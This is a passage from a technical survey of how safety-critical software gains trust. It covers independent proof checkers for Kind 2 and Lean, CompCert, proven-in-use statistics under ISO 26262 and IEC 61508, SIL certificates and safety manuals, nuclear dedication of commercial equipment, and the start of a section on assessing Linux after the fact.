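Kind 2 may need a long and intricate search to find a suitable φ, but checking the three statements does not depend on how it found φ. A separate solver proves the statements and writes out each proof in detail, and a much simpler checker goes through the steps. If the checker is sound, a bug in Kind 2's search or in the solver may leave the user without a valid proof, but it cannot cause a false result.

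The applicant can therefore leave the large programs unqualified and concentrate on the checker, which is easier to review. Frequent releases also become less of a problem, because developers can improve the search without changing the checker. However, the checker does not catch errors in Kind 2's translation of the engineer's model into logic, which could lead to a valid proof about the wrong system. To guard against this, Kind 2 can compare its translation with that of a second tool, JKind, and produce a certificate that the two agree.

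### Proving the tool itself: CompCert

CompCert, a C compiler from the French research institute Inria, has a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it generates behaves as the source program prescribes. The engine maker MTU used CompCert for the control software of emergency diesel generators in nuclear power plants, under the nuclear standard IEC 60880. CompCert's qualification relied on the proof for the steps it covers. Other steps, such as assembling and linking the final program, needed separate checks.

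Test results support this division. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found errors in every one, but the errors in CompCert were outside the proved part. An aircraft developer might still gain little from a compiler like CompCert, because DO-178C requires tests of the compiled program anyway. Cofer had the same doubt about compilers as about qualified code generators.

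### Independent checkers for Lean

Lean, a widely used proof assistant, was designed around a small core program, called the kernel, that checks proofs however users or automated tools construct them. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that users still have to trust the kernel, and that the kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one the user meant to prove. A soundness bug in the kernel could let Lean accept a false statement. A second, independently written kernel protects against such a bug unless it has the same one.

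Lean 3 had several external checkers, and nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel during its release history. The redesign for Lean 4 made the old checkers unusable. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presented a replacement written in Lean, which the Equational Theories Project then used to recheck its proofs. In a February forum thread, Bailey and Breitner (2026) counted five separate checkers on Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site. By late November, the site listed 36 entries, in languages including Rust, Haskell and COBOL. Two are versions of the official kernel and some others are variants of one another, so fewer than 36 are independent checkers.

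The arena tests each entry on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof. The official kernel classified all 247 proofs correctly, as did several other entries. One of these, nano-lean, checked Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about a minute of processor time, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel. Lean4Lean rejected every invalid proof but also seven valid ones, an error that delays work but does not endanger anyone. The tests can reveal an unsound checker, but passing them does not prove that a checker is sound.

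A proof from an untrusted source creates another risk, because Lean files can run arbitrary code when a user builds them. For these proofs, the Lean manual recommends external checkers along with a program called Comparator. Comparator runs the submitted files in a sandbox and checks that they prove the statement the user posed, using only the axioms the user allows. Its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists what the user has to trust, including the sandbox and the kernel. If the user also turns on Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, only one of the two kernels has to be correct.

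An aircraft developer who wanted credit for a Lean proof would still have to write operational requirements for the checker, freeze its version and analyse its known problems. The arena's tests could provide some of the evidence for TQL-5. But the checkers, the tests and the version of Lean all change between rounds of the arena, so the developer would have to keep the results for the version in use and repeat the tests after an update.

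## Trusting the operating record: proven-in-use arguments

Car makers and plant engineers can sometimes qualify a component on its service history alone, which earns little credit in aviation. They call this a proven-in-use argument. According to *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), IEC 61508 defines it as showing that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for every safety function using the component to reach its required safety integrity level (SIL). ISO 26262 has its own version for cars, and IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, has a looser one called "prior use".

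### The case for experience

A test plan covers only the conditions its writers thought of, but drivers and plant operators use the product in climates, states of repair and sequences of operation that nobody listed. Analog Devices, a chip maker, studied nearly 4,000 car recalls from January 2020 to July 2024. Of these, 1,268 involved electrical or electronic systems, and the company attributed more than 70 per cent of those to faults in the design or specification of hardware or software. The manufacturers' checks had missed these faults before the cars went on sale.

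Replacing a long-serving component discards the experience gained from operating it and may introduce new faults. Some old software also has no suitable development record. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) mentions process-control software that is widely used in Europe but whose developers did not follow IEC 61508. If only the development record counted, plants would have to replace this software however well it had worked.

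The recalls also show a problem with the argument. When a manufacturer repairs a fault found in service, it changes the component, and most of the operating record comes from the old version. The rules therefore have to define which version a record applies to, as well as how long the record must be.

### ISO 26262-8 clause 14, step by step

Clause 14 allows field data to replace development to the standard if the data show that the component is at least as safe as one developed that way. The most detailed public account is Schlummer's doctoral thesis, *Beitrag zur Entwicklung einer alternativen Vorgehensweise für eine Proven-in-Use-Argumentation in der Automobilindustrie* (2012), which is based on the 2010 draft of the standard's first edition.

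The manufacturer first defines the "candidate", which may be a whole system, a hardware or software component, an algorithm or a test specification. The candidate's definition and conditions of use must match those of something already in service, exactly or very closely. The manufacturer describes the candidate's interfaces, environment and performance in its old use, and the safety goals and ASIL it must meet in the new one. A candidate without an ASIL counts as ASIL D.

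Clause 14 lists several uses, including moving a component to another vehicle and adopting a mass-market product from outside the car industry. Schlummer reports that some experts nevertheless see no possible use for the clause, because ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012) exempts older systems, as does the new draft. He disagrees, citing the uses the clause lists.

Engineers next carry out a change analysis, listing every change to the candidate's design or implementation, including software corrections and new development tools. A change to configuration or calibration data counts if it could affect a safety goal. Changes in the candidate's surroundings also count, such as a new position in the car or an update to a component that exchanges data with it. The engineers must show that none of these changes affects safety.

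The manufacturer then collects field data covering at least a year of operation for each observed unit and searches the data for "observable incidents". These are events that the manufacturer can detect, that the candidate caused, and that could have led to the violation of a safety goal. An event can count even if nobody was hurt and the candidate did not fail completely. Schlummer objects that almost any fault has some potential to violate a safety goal, so two engineers could count different numbers of incidents in the same data.

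The rate of these incidents must stay below a limit that depends on the ASIL. ASIL B and ASIL C share a limit, and Schlummer found no explanation for this in the draft. The draft also allowed an interim limit three times as high for a candidate with no incidents so far, again without a reason for the factor of three.

### How many hours are enough

A fleet with no incidents might simply not have run for long enough. Clause 14 therefore sets a minimum total of service hours:

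T = MTTF × χ²(CL; 2f + 2) / 2

Here T is the total operating time of all units, MTTF is the target mean time to failure (one divided by the rate limit), CL is the confidence level, and f is the number of incidents. The term χ²(CL; n) is the value that a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom falls below with probability CL.

With no incidents, n is 2, and a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom stays below x with probability 1 − e^(−x/2). Setting this equal to CL gives x = −2 ln(1 − CL), and the formula becomes:

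T = MTTF × −ln(1 − CL)

The multiplier is 1.2 at 70 per cent confidence, 3.0 at 95 per cent and 4.6 at 99 per cent. According to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, ISO 26262 requires only 70 per cent. A component whose incident rate was exactly at the limit would therefore have a 30 per cent chance of completing the required hours without an incident, compared with 5 per cent if the standard required 95 per cent confidence.

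| ASIL | Limit on incidents per hour | Hours required, no incidents | Hours required, one incident | For comparison: no incidents at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁷ | 12 million | 24 million | 30 million |
| B and C | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 244 million | 300 million |
| D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion | 2.4 billion | 3.0 billion |

Suppose an ASIL D candidate is installed in a million cars, each of which runs for 400 hours a year, a common industry assumption. The fleet accumulates 400 million hours a year, so it reaches the required 1.2 billion after three years without an incident. One incident raises the requirement to 2.4 billion hours, or about six years. At 95 per cent confidence, the fleet would need seven and a half years even with no incidents.

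In practice, a manufacturer may stop receiving data on its cars when the warranty ends. Schlummer considers a model with a two-year warranty and sales of 30,000 cars a month, a rate he calls utopian. At most 720,000 cars are under warranty at once. On those assumptions, the proven-in-use argument requires a little over five years of production with no incidents, or about nine and a half years with one. Schlummer's own figure for the one-incident case is 76 months, which is closer to the result if hours after the warranty also count. Either way, the model may be near the end of its production run before the argument succeeds, and for a low-volume model it would never succeed.

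Cars are one of the few products for which anyone could hope to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour from service. A million cars drive 10⁷ hours in about nine days, while the aircraft fleet in Rushby's example takes its whole life to fly that many, so car fleets could probably meet the limit more easily. Schlummer thinks aircraft fleets could, and he considers the limits for cars far too strict because 10⁻⁹ per hour is also aviation's limit for catastrophic failures.

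### Whether software has a failure rate

The formula assumes that incidents occur independently and at a constant rate. Schlummer doubts this even for electronics, because complex car components often fail more in their early months. The draft also did not explain how to compare a varying rate with a constant limit.

The assumption that failures occur randomly at a constant rate looks even stranger for software, because software failures are systematic. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) argue that the randomness comes from the software's environment. If the environment triggers many independent faults, each one rarely, and the pattern of use stays the same, the total count of failures approaches a Poisson process, the usual model for random events at a constant rate. They think standards committees can safely use this model if assessors check that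 these conditions hold.

Ladkin and Littlewood accept the mathematics but think its conditions rarely hold. Colleagues had told them of developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" from their logs and derive a SIL from them. One condition is that nothing left over from an earlier run affects the next. The Linux kernel violates this condition because it leaves part of its memory uninitialised at start-up to seed its random-number generator. An emergency shutdown function that returns to a fixed initial state after each use fits the model much better. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often real software resembles the shutdown function.

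### Route 2S in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 offers three routes for existing software. Route 1S is development to the standard, Route 2S is proven in use, and Route 3S is assessment after development. For Route 2S, Part 3 of the 2010 edition refers to clause 7.4.10 of Part 2, which requires, among other things, an impact analysis of any differences between the old and new operating environments. But Part 2 excludes software. IEC's technical specification TS 61508-3-1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), provides rules for software, but only for SIL 1 and SIL 2 claims.

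The specification defines a reused function by its requirements, not by a piece of code, and the applicant must have a description of it that includes its previous use. The main conditions are strict:

- The record must document every combination of input data, order of execution and timing that the claim covers and the new use will produce.
- Those combinations must have occurred in the old use with the same relative frequency as in the new one.
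- The hardware, including the processor, memory and clock, must be identical, and so must the pattern of demands on the software.
- The applicant must show that the documentation is complete, and must also analyse and test the software on the hardware that will run it.

A small function with a few discrete inputs might satisfy these rules. The IEC concedes that doing so could be difficult for software with analogue inputs or a clock signal. Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how an operating system could satisfy the rules, since the exact sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown almost never repeats.

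Annex D of Part 7 gives the operating hours required for each SIL. It uses the zero-failure formula at 95 or 99 per cent confidence, with the lowest failure rate in each SIL's range. SIL 2, for example, allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, so the annex uses 10⁻⁷ and requires 30 million failure-free hours at 95 per cent confidence. Analog Devices suggests that this is justified because the component is only one part of a safety function and should use only a tenth of the function's failure allowance. For functions that act only on demand, engineers count demands instead of hours. To show a failure probability below one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, they need 3,000 demands without a failure.

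Schäbe and Braband applied such thresholds to the two accidents that opened this subject. They estimate that the Therac-25 had about 50,000 hours of apparently flawless use on the day before the first overdose. Even the lenient end of the SIL 1 range requires 300,000 hours. The Ariane 4 record is much shorter still, at 116 flights of roughly an hour each. On these estimates, a reviewer could have rejected both records as too short, even without noticing that the conditions of use had changed.

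Other thresholds are harder to reconcile with the statistics. Schlummer cites a rule on "field experience" in IEC 61508 that requires ten systems in different applications, 100,000 operating hours and at least a year of records. At 95 per cent confidence, 100,000 failure-free hours show only that the failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a bound too high even for SIL 1. The railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours for SIL 3 and SIL 4, together with a safety analysis and records of minor changes. By the same calculation, the hours alone would support only SIL 1. These thresholds may be sensible minimum conditions alongside other evidence, but they do not demonstrate the failure rate that the level implies.

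Ladkin and Littlewood found Annex D sparse and sometimes misleading, and set out to replace it. IEC has revised the annex for the third edition, but the change to Part 3 may matter more. IEC (2026) has moved the requirements of TS 61508-3-1 into the main text and extended them beyond the specification's limit of SIL 2 to systematic capability 3 and 4, which correspond to SIL 3 and SIL 4. Few applicants could support a SIL 4 claim for continuous operation from service hours alone, because the 2010 annex's method would require 3 billion failure-free hours for 95 per cent confidence.

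### Prior use in the process industries

IEC 61511 covers the instruments and controllers that protect chemical plants and similar installations. The edition in force is the 2016 text with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026). Schlummer summarises the evidence that the earlier edition required for prior use: the manufacturer's quality and configuration management, proper identification and specification of the device, its performance under comparable demands in a similar environment, and the extent of the experience. A plant's list of approved equipment could serve as evidence of that experience.

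His summary includes no fixed number of hours. This suits a plant with a few dozen valves of one type, which could never collect 30 million hours, but it relies more on the judgement of whoever decides whether two environments are "similar".

NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation technology, reduced this problem by pooling data. From 2002 it collected failure reports on about 40,000 protective systems in roughly 40 companies and derived typical failure rates for groups of devices. A company that uses the listed devices can rely on these rates instead of proving each device itself.

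### What the records leave out

Many failures never reach the record. Schlummer points out that car makers built their warranty databases mainly to settle payments with dealers, and that repairs at independent garages do not appear in them. According to ZVEI's *Field failure analysis*, a guide from the German electronics industry, only a sample of failed parts goes back to the manufacturer. A restart may also clear a software glitch, or a redundant channel may hide it.

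To catch more failures, ISO 26262 also counts incidents that caused no harm. Wiedenhofer explains in *Field Monitoring and the Continuous Pursuit of Functional Safety* that the standard makes the manufacturer responsible for monitoring its products after release. TS 61508-3-1 requires evidence that the documentation is complete. But the hours formula makes no allowance for missing reports. If only half of all incidents reach the manufacturer, the million-car fleet needs six years without a report instead of three.

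A report may also omit details that an assessor needs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can stop a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and a coarse log may not distinguish the two. The paper shows that an assessor who tries to use such a log conservatively can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Schlummer's partial remedy for ordinary cars is to match warranty claims with the fault codes stored in the same vehicle. Even then, he cites experience that typing errors can make up to 20 per cent of database entries unusable.

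Manufacturers often have to guess operating hours because they know when they built a car but seldom how long it has run, and some components spend years on a shelf as spares. Raising the assumed use from 400 to 500 hours a year adds 25 per cent to the operating record with no change in actual use. ISO 26262's one-year minimum for each unit excludes very short histories but does not correct the estimate. Schäbe and Braband would require records of actual use, including periods when a unit was out of service. Schlummer instead estimates use from the mileage that garages record at each repair.

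Software versions also change while the record accumulates. Schäbe and Braband hold that a component usually becomes a different one when its developers fix a bug, and according to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the standards require the same software binary and the same chip throughout. ISO 26262 is more flexible, because engineers can keep the record if their change analysis shows that a change does not affect safety. IEC 61511 relies on the manufacturer's configuration management to establish which version a plant has. These provisions do not help a component that needs a safety-relevant correction every year, since in the example above it would never complete three years unchanged. Salako and Muhammad cite statistical methods that carry over some credit from the old version, on the assumption that the change was an improvement.

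Finally, the total may combine hours from cars with important differences. The same control unit can be in diesel and petrol cars, saloons and estates, and ISO 26262 adds up the hours from all of them. If a fault can occur only in a diesel version that makes up 5 per cent of the hours, the 1.2 billion hours of an ASIL D record include only 60 million from that version. That is enough to support a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or twenty times the limit. The change analysis should reveal such differences if engineers know that they matter. TS 61508-3-1 avoids the problem by requiring the hardware and demands to be identical, but this discards most of the fleet's experience. The field-experience rule in IEC 61508 instead favours variety, since ten different applications are more likely to expose a hidden fault than ten copies of one. However, variety makes a single failure rate for the whole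 fleet harder to interpret.

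## Trusting a certified component and its safety manual

Under IEC 61508, an assessor examines a component once, for stated conditions of use, and every integrator who meets those conditions can rely on the result. This is useful for new products, because buyers cannot wait for hundreds of millions of hours of service and few of them could examine the source code.

### The case for assessing once

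A supplier may refuse to open its code and records to every customer but agree to open them once, to an assessor whose findings all its customers can use. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), a common position of nuclear regulators and their technical advisers from Europe, Canada, South Korea and China, recognises this benefit. It adds that the team qualifying a product for general use may be more independent than a team inside the project that wants to use it.

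Separate assessments also give uneven results. In the American nuclear industry, each buyer of digital equipment traditionally sent its own specialists to review the supplier. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items* (2022), these reviews depend heavily on engineering judgement and can vary from one reviewer to another.

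Most importantly, the supplier has to write down the conditions under which its claims hold. The Ariane board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limits. The FAA's acceptance letters for reusable software components also record such limits, but only after the component has gone through certification as part of one product.

### What the supplier claims

Under IEC 61508, a component is a compliant item if its supplier claims that it meets stated clauses of the standard. The supplier expresses the claim about design faults as a systematic capability, graded from SC 1 to SC 4. An SC 3 component gives enough confidence against systematic failures for use in a SIL 3 function. A supplier usually justifies the grade by developing the component to the standard, although a service record or a later assessment (Routes 2S and 3S) can also support it.

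*Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, includes the standard's definition. Under that definition, the grade applies only to a specified function, and only if the integrator follows the instructions in the component's safety manual. An SC 3 controller therefore has no systematic capability for a function its manual does not cover, even if the code is the same.

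Part 2 of the standard, on complete systems and their hardware, and Part 3, on software, each have an Annex D on safety manuals. The IEC made the software annex a binding part of the standard and describes its contents as additional requirements, so a device with embedded software has to satisfy both. Together they cover six kinds of information:

| Subject | What the supplier provides | What the integrator does with it |
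|---|---|---|
| Function | A description of each safety function and its interfaces | Checks that it matches the function the plant needs |
| Configuration | Hardware and software versions and permitted settings | Installs the version that the assessor examined |
| Failure modes | The ways each function can fail, estimated rates for hardware failures, and which failures the device detects itself | Calculates the failure probability of the whole safety function |
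| Constraints | Environmental limits, maintenance needs and demands on the surrounding system | Turns them into requirements and tests |
| Known anomalies | Unresolved faults and their effects | Decides whether they matter in this plant |
| Supporting evidence | The basis for the claims, such as test and assessment records | Uses it in the safety argument for the plant |

### From an assumption to a test

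The *FMEDA Report Pulsar R96* analyses how a level transmitter can fail. A plant might use such a device to stop a tank from overflowing. The report puts the transmitter's safe failure fraction between 90 and 99 per cent, which satisfies the standard's limits on hardware design for a single device at up to SIL 2. Engineers calculate the fraction from three failure rates:

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

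Here λS is the rate of safe failures, λDD the rate of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect, and λDU the rate of dangerous failures that they miss. The result for the transmitter rests on the assumption that the plant has programmed its logic solver, the separate controller that triggers the safety action, to detect currents above and below the normal scale.

Transmitters commonly report a level as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. When a transmitter detects an internal fault, it forces the current outside that range. A logic solver that is not programmed to treat such a current as a fault could interpret 3.6 milliamperes as a nearly empty tank and let the tank keep filling.

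Suppose that, of every 1,000 transmitter failures, 300 are safe, 620 are dangerous but detected, and 80 are dangerous and undetected. The safe failure fraction is 92 per cent. If the logic solver ignores the fault current, the 620 detected failures also count as undetected, and the fraction falls to 30 per cent. The plant then has nearly nine times as many undetected dangerous failures with the same transmitter.

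The integrator therefore writes a requirement for the logic solver's program. For example, any current below 3.6 or above 21 milliamperes must count as a fault and close the inlet valve within two seconds. A test of the transmitter alone could not have found the mistake, so an engineer disconnects the transmitter, uses a calibrator to feed the logic solver one current below 3.6 milliamperes and one above 21, and times how long the valve takes to close. The test record refers to the assumption in the manual.

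### Who issues a SIL certificate

IEC 61508 requires an independent functional safety assessment but not a certificate. The IEC does not attest conformity itself and accepts no responsibility for the certification bodies that do.

The CASS Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, guidance for a British assessment scheme, sets out how independent an assessor should be. The assessor should be at least an independent person at SIL 1, an independent person or department at SIL 2, an independent department or organisation at SIL 3, and an independent organisation at SIL 4. A large company's own staff can count as the "independent organisation" if they have separate management and resources. The purpose is to have someone other than the developers look for mistakes, and an outside certifier is only one way to do that. Customers still like certificates because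 they cannot easily judge how independent a supplier's own assessors are.

In the United States, the company exida issues most certificates, and TÜV Rheinland is a major certifier in Germany. National accreditation bodies, ANAB for exida and DAkkS for TÜV Rheinland, check the certifiers against ISO/IEC 17065, a general standard for organisations that certify products. The accreditation bodies review one another through the International Accreditation Forum.

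According to the NRC, the certifier examines the hardware and software design, the manufacturing and quality procedures, the built-in fault detection, an analysis of failure modes and rates, and any failure data from the field. The certifier then issues a certificate and a longer report. *IEC 61508 Assessment* (Medoff and Yozallinas, 2018) is one such report, published for exida. It covers an Emerson safety controller, names the Emerson company that makes it as the customer, and lists the assessed parts by part number, so a buyer can check whether a particular module was assessed.

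Assessors need more than a checklist of documents, because the same technique can give strong or weak evidence. The CASS Association repeats an informal three-grade scale of rigour from IEC 61508. The lowest grade is testing based mainly on judgement, the middle grade is testing against objective criteria such as coverage, and the highest is systematic reasoning such as formal proof. The lowest grade may be enough at SIL 1 and SIL 2, but developers should aim for the middle grade at SIL 3 where they can. The CASS guidance covers the software inside a device but not the program an integrator writes for a particular plant.

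### A SIL 3 certificate is not a SIL 3 safety function

A SIL applies to a complete safety function, such as detecting high pressure and closing a valve, but the certificate covers only one component of it. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the permitted ranges for the average probability of failure of functions that act on demand: from 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ for SIL 3, from 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² for SIL 2, and from 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ for SIL 1.

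Suppose a plant combines a SIL 3 logic solver with an ordinary pressure sensor and valve. The function fails if any one of them fails, so their small probabilities approximately add up:

| Component | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | 0.0015 |
| Certified logic solver | 0.0002 |
| Valve, tested every year | 0.0060 |
| Whole function | 0.0077 |

The function reaches only SIL 2, and would stay there even with a perfect logic solver, which would improve the total to 0.0075. Maintenance has a larger effect, because the average probability for a single component is roughly λDU × T / 2, where T is the time between tests that would reveal a hidden failure. If the plant tests the valve every two years instead of every year, the valve's figure doubles to 0.0120 and the total rises to 0.0137, which is SIL 1.

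These sums cover only random hardware failures, so the integrator must also check that every component has enough systematic capability. In *FMEDA Report*, an exida analysis of a Stahl device, Hochhaus (2018) warns that the SIL listed for the hardware design does not imply that the device meets all of IEC 61508. The user must still show that the device has a suitable systematic capability and that the entire safety function meets its failure target.

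### The automotive safety element out of context

A chip maker may sell the same processor for brakes, steering and battery control, and cannot know the safety requirements of every car. ISO 26262 allows it to develop the processor as a "safety element out of context". The chip maker assumes a set of safety requirements, an ASIL and a surrounding design, develops the processor to satisfy them, and documents the assumptions of use.

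Suppose the chip maker assumes that a separate watchdog circuit will restart an unresponsive processor within 10 milliseconds. The integrator checks this assumption against the actual car. If the car's watchdog takes 50 milliseconds, the integrator can replace the watchdog, ask the chip maker for a change, or show that the steering remains safe during the longer delay.

An integrator has conditions to check with both a compliant item and an element out of context, but the automotive method puts more emphasis on the requirements themselves. An element may meet all its assumed requirements and still be wrong for the car. An integrator who checks only the ASIL would miss this, because the ASIL indicates how rigorously the chip maker worked, not what the processor has to do.

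Nuclear plants face the same difficulty with platforms, which are general-purpose sets of hardware, operating software and function libraries. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software wants the people who qualify a platform to anticipate its applications, define its conditions of use, and build a representative system to test it. They can still evaluate some properties fully only in the real application, such as the load on the communication network, which depends on how much data the plant's own programs send.

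### The field record of certified equipment

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, tested whether SIL certificates predict reliability by collecting failure data on certified logic solvers from industries that already used them. *Risk informed design* (Gibson, 2022), an EPRI presentation, reports no software common cause failures at the platform level in more than 2 billion combined hours. In such a failure, one software fault disables several redundant units together. The Nuclear Energy Institute gives a lower total of 1.6 billion hours and says the platforms had a systematic capability of SC 3.

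The study also compared the hardware failure rates on the certificates with those in the field. Andrew Nack, an industry presenter, described the results to the NRC's independent advisers at a meeting transcribed in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital I&C Subcommittee* (2022). In all cases but one, the products failed less often than the rates on their certificates. The exception led its manufacturer to find and correct a systematic problem in production. The accuracy of the certified rates affects risk assessments. An NRC review of four industries found that all but NASA relied on SIL classification and used the reliability data for certified equipment directly in those assessments.

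For 2 billion hours without a failure, the zero-failure formula for service records gives an upper bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour at 95 per cent confidence, which is better than SIL 3 requires. But the hours came from several products. If ten platforms had contributed equally, each would have 200 million hours, less than the 300 million that the 2010 edition's method would require for SIL 3. If EPRI counted each redundant unit's hours separately, there were even fewer hours in which a whole system could have suffered a common cause failure.

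Most shutdown systems also spend nearly all their time on standby, so a fault that appears only during an emergency could go undetected for many operating hours. A nuclear plant might also produce conditions that never occurred in the oil and chemical industries. The finding covers platforms, not the programs written for each plant. The Nuclear Energy Institute's draft extends it to those programs on the grounds that their developers would follow the same standard. This is an extrapolation, because each program is new and has no comparable record.

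The study had no comparison group either. At the advisers' meeting, Vesna Dimitrijevic asked for failure data on uncertified equipment, and Nack replied that EPRI had not collected any. Another member, Vicki Bier, pointed out that uncertified equipment is not necessarily less reliable, although buyers have less assurance that it will stay reliable. The data are good evidence that certified platforms work well in service, but they cannot show how much of that is due to certification, since companies that seek certificates may have been more careful to begin with.

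### Certificates in American nuclear plants

American nuclear plants can buy safety equipment from suppliers with a nuclear quality assurance programme, or buy ordinary commercial equipment and "dedicate" it. Dedication is an acceptance process that gives reasonable assurance that the item will perform its safety function. The buyer verifies the item's physical characteristics, such as size, its performance characteristics, such as response time, and its dependability. Tests and inspections can usually establish the first two. Dependability is harder to test because it depends on how the supplier developed the software, so buyers traditionally judged it by surveying the supplier and reviewing the product's operating history.

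NEI 17-06, a guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute, lets a SIL certificate take the place of this work on dependability. The Federal Register (2022) announced on 3 November that the NRC had issued Regulatory Guide 1.250, which endorses the guideline with clarifications. Under the guideline, the buyer:

1. works out the requirements of the plant's safety function, including the SIL it needs
2. checks that the certificate is valid and covers that function at a sufficient systematic capability
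3. confirms that a member of the international accreditation system has accredited the certifier for IEC 61508
4. accepts the certifier's work as a service suitable for nuclear use
5. tests the remaining physical and performance characteristics in the usual way.

The required SIL can be lower than the equipment's nuclear classification suggests. Dinesh Taneja of the NRC gave the example of control room ventilation, which is classified as safety-related at many reactors. The system's chillers are more likely to fail than its digital controls, so an extremely reliable controller would add little to the system's reliability.

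The guide still calls for buyers to supervise the certifiers. In the text it gave its advisers in September 2022, the NRC expected the industry to observe the certification process every three years. Several companies can share the work, but each remains responsible for the result. Buyers should also check every certificate with its issuer to guard against forgeries.

An earlier draft of the guideline left the supervision of certifiers vague, and NRC staff asked how anyone would verify that they met ISO/IEC 17065. Industry representatives then watched ANAB assess exida and doubted that ANAB looked deeply enough into exida's method for applying IEC 61508. The guideline now includes a checklist for questioning the certifier directly. Buyers can skip it only when an observation shows that the accreditation body is rigorous enough. The NRC's advisory committee concluded that the guidance was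 sufficient for the dependability part of dedication.

The NRC endorsed only the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. When certifiers move to the third edition, and until the NRC reviews it, each buyer will have to verify that the dependability requirements have not changed in substance.

### Regulators who want to see the evidence

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software accepts certificates as supporting evidence but gives them less weight because they do not concern a particular plant. The plant's operator must identify every difference between the certified item and the one it will install, including any difference in software version, and justify relying on the certificate despite each one. The operator also needs enough expertise to judge the assessor's evidence for itself.

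For the most critical systems, the task force wants pre-existing software to undergo the same analysis and review of the finished product as new software. If the specification is missing, engineers may have to reconstruct it from the code. They must test the functions the plant will use and show that nobody can trigger the unused functions in a way that interferes with those. Operating experience can add support, but only if engineers adjust for differences in version and use. A smart sensor, which contains its own software, normally belongs to the same safety class as the system around it, even though it is small.

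Both approaches require the operator to show that the component suits the plant. Under the American guide, the operator can rely on the certifier's judgement of dependability and supervise how the certifier works, whereas the task force wants the operator and the regulator to be able to review the detailed assessment. The task force's position is not legally binding, and national rules vary. The NRC takes part in the task force's meetings and publishes the document as a technical reference, but does not endorse it for regulatory use. *Software certification in nuclear I&C components* (Guerra, Hinde and Phillips, 2022), a study for Nordic nuclear plants, also found that countries and industries differ in how far they accept certificates and often add their own requirements.

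The stricter approach makes more sense where a single fault could defeat a reactor's main protection. But it saves less, because each operator repeats some of the assessor's work, and the supplier may refuse to provide the documents.

### Payment, secrecy and unread manuals

Manufacturers pay the companies that certify their products. At the NRC advisers' meeting, Bier compared the risk this creates to that of the big accounting firms, which had become too close to the companies they audited. Nack replied that manufacturers pay whether or not their product passes, and that customers would abandon a certifier if the products it certified often failed. This reply is only partly convincing, because a manufacturer with new products every year can still move to a more lenient certifier, and a rare software fault might take decades to damage anyone's reputation.

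Supervision by buyers has a similar weakness. Charles Brown, who chaired the meeting, observed that a plant already using certified equipment has a reason not to find fault with the certifier. Another industry representative answered that ANAB's audits of exida had raised problems, and that the auditors returned the next year to check whether exida had solved them. This is better evidence than the argument from reputation, because it shows that at least one supervisor has found fault.

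Limited access to documents makes all of this harder to check. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software warns that the limits of a certificate may appear only in a supporting report that the buyer cannot immediately obtain. It wants anyone who commissions a certification to agree in advance on access to the evidence. That does not help a buyer whose supplier commissioned the certificate years earlier. Some reports are public, however, including the one on the Emerson controller. The standard can also be hard to obtain. Brown's subcommittee met to review the American guide without a copy of IEC 61508 because the NRC's subscription restricted sharing.

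Even a complete manual does not help if the integrator ignores it. According to the task force, users sometimes assume that a certified device is safe in every application. IEC 61508 makes them responsible for following the manual, which establishes fault after an accident but may not prevent the accident. The task force therefore recommends software checks or locks that prevent uses nobody has specified and tested. For example, a routine that rejects velocities above its tested range guards against misuse even if the engineer has not read the manual. The system must then respond safely to the rejection, and not shut down as Ariane 5's inertial units did.

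## Assessing existing software after the fact

Unlike most suppliers of certified components, the developers of Linux, the open-source operating system kernel, did not start with a safety standard in mind. A manufacturer who wants to use Linux in a car or an industrial machine therefore has to reconstruct the missing safety evidence or replace it with something else. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both allow this, and several groups have tried it since 2012.

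### The case for rebuilding the evidence

Linux cannot be certified by the usual routes. *SIL2LinuxMP*, which describes an attempt by the industry association OSADL to certify it, rules out compliant development because open-source programmers do not work to a safety standard. Proven-in-use arguments also fail, because each change to the kernel would restart the data collection. OSADL therefore rejects the idea that Linux is safe simply because so many people use it.

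Much of the evidence that standards require concerns the finished software, so engineers can produce that evidence at any time. A test written today can find the same fault as one written ten years ago. Engineers can also study open-source code and its change history without a supplier's permission. OSADL adds that much of the paperwork is the same for every Linux-based system, so companies can share the cost.

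Stricter industries already accept some evidence and documentation produced after the software was written. An aircraft supplier can add the evidence a level C library needs to qualify for level A, and nuclear regulators may ask engineers to reconstruct a missing specification from the code.

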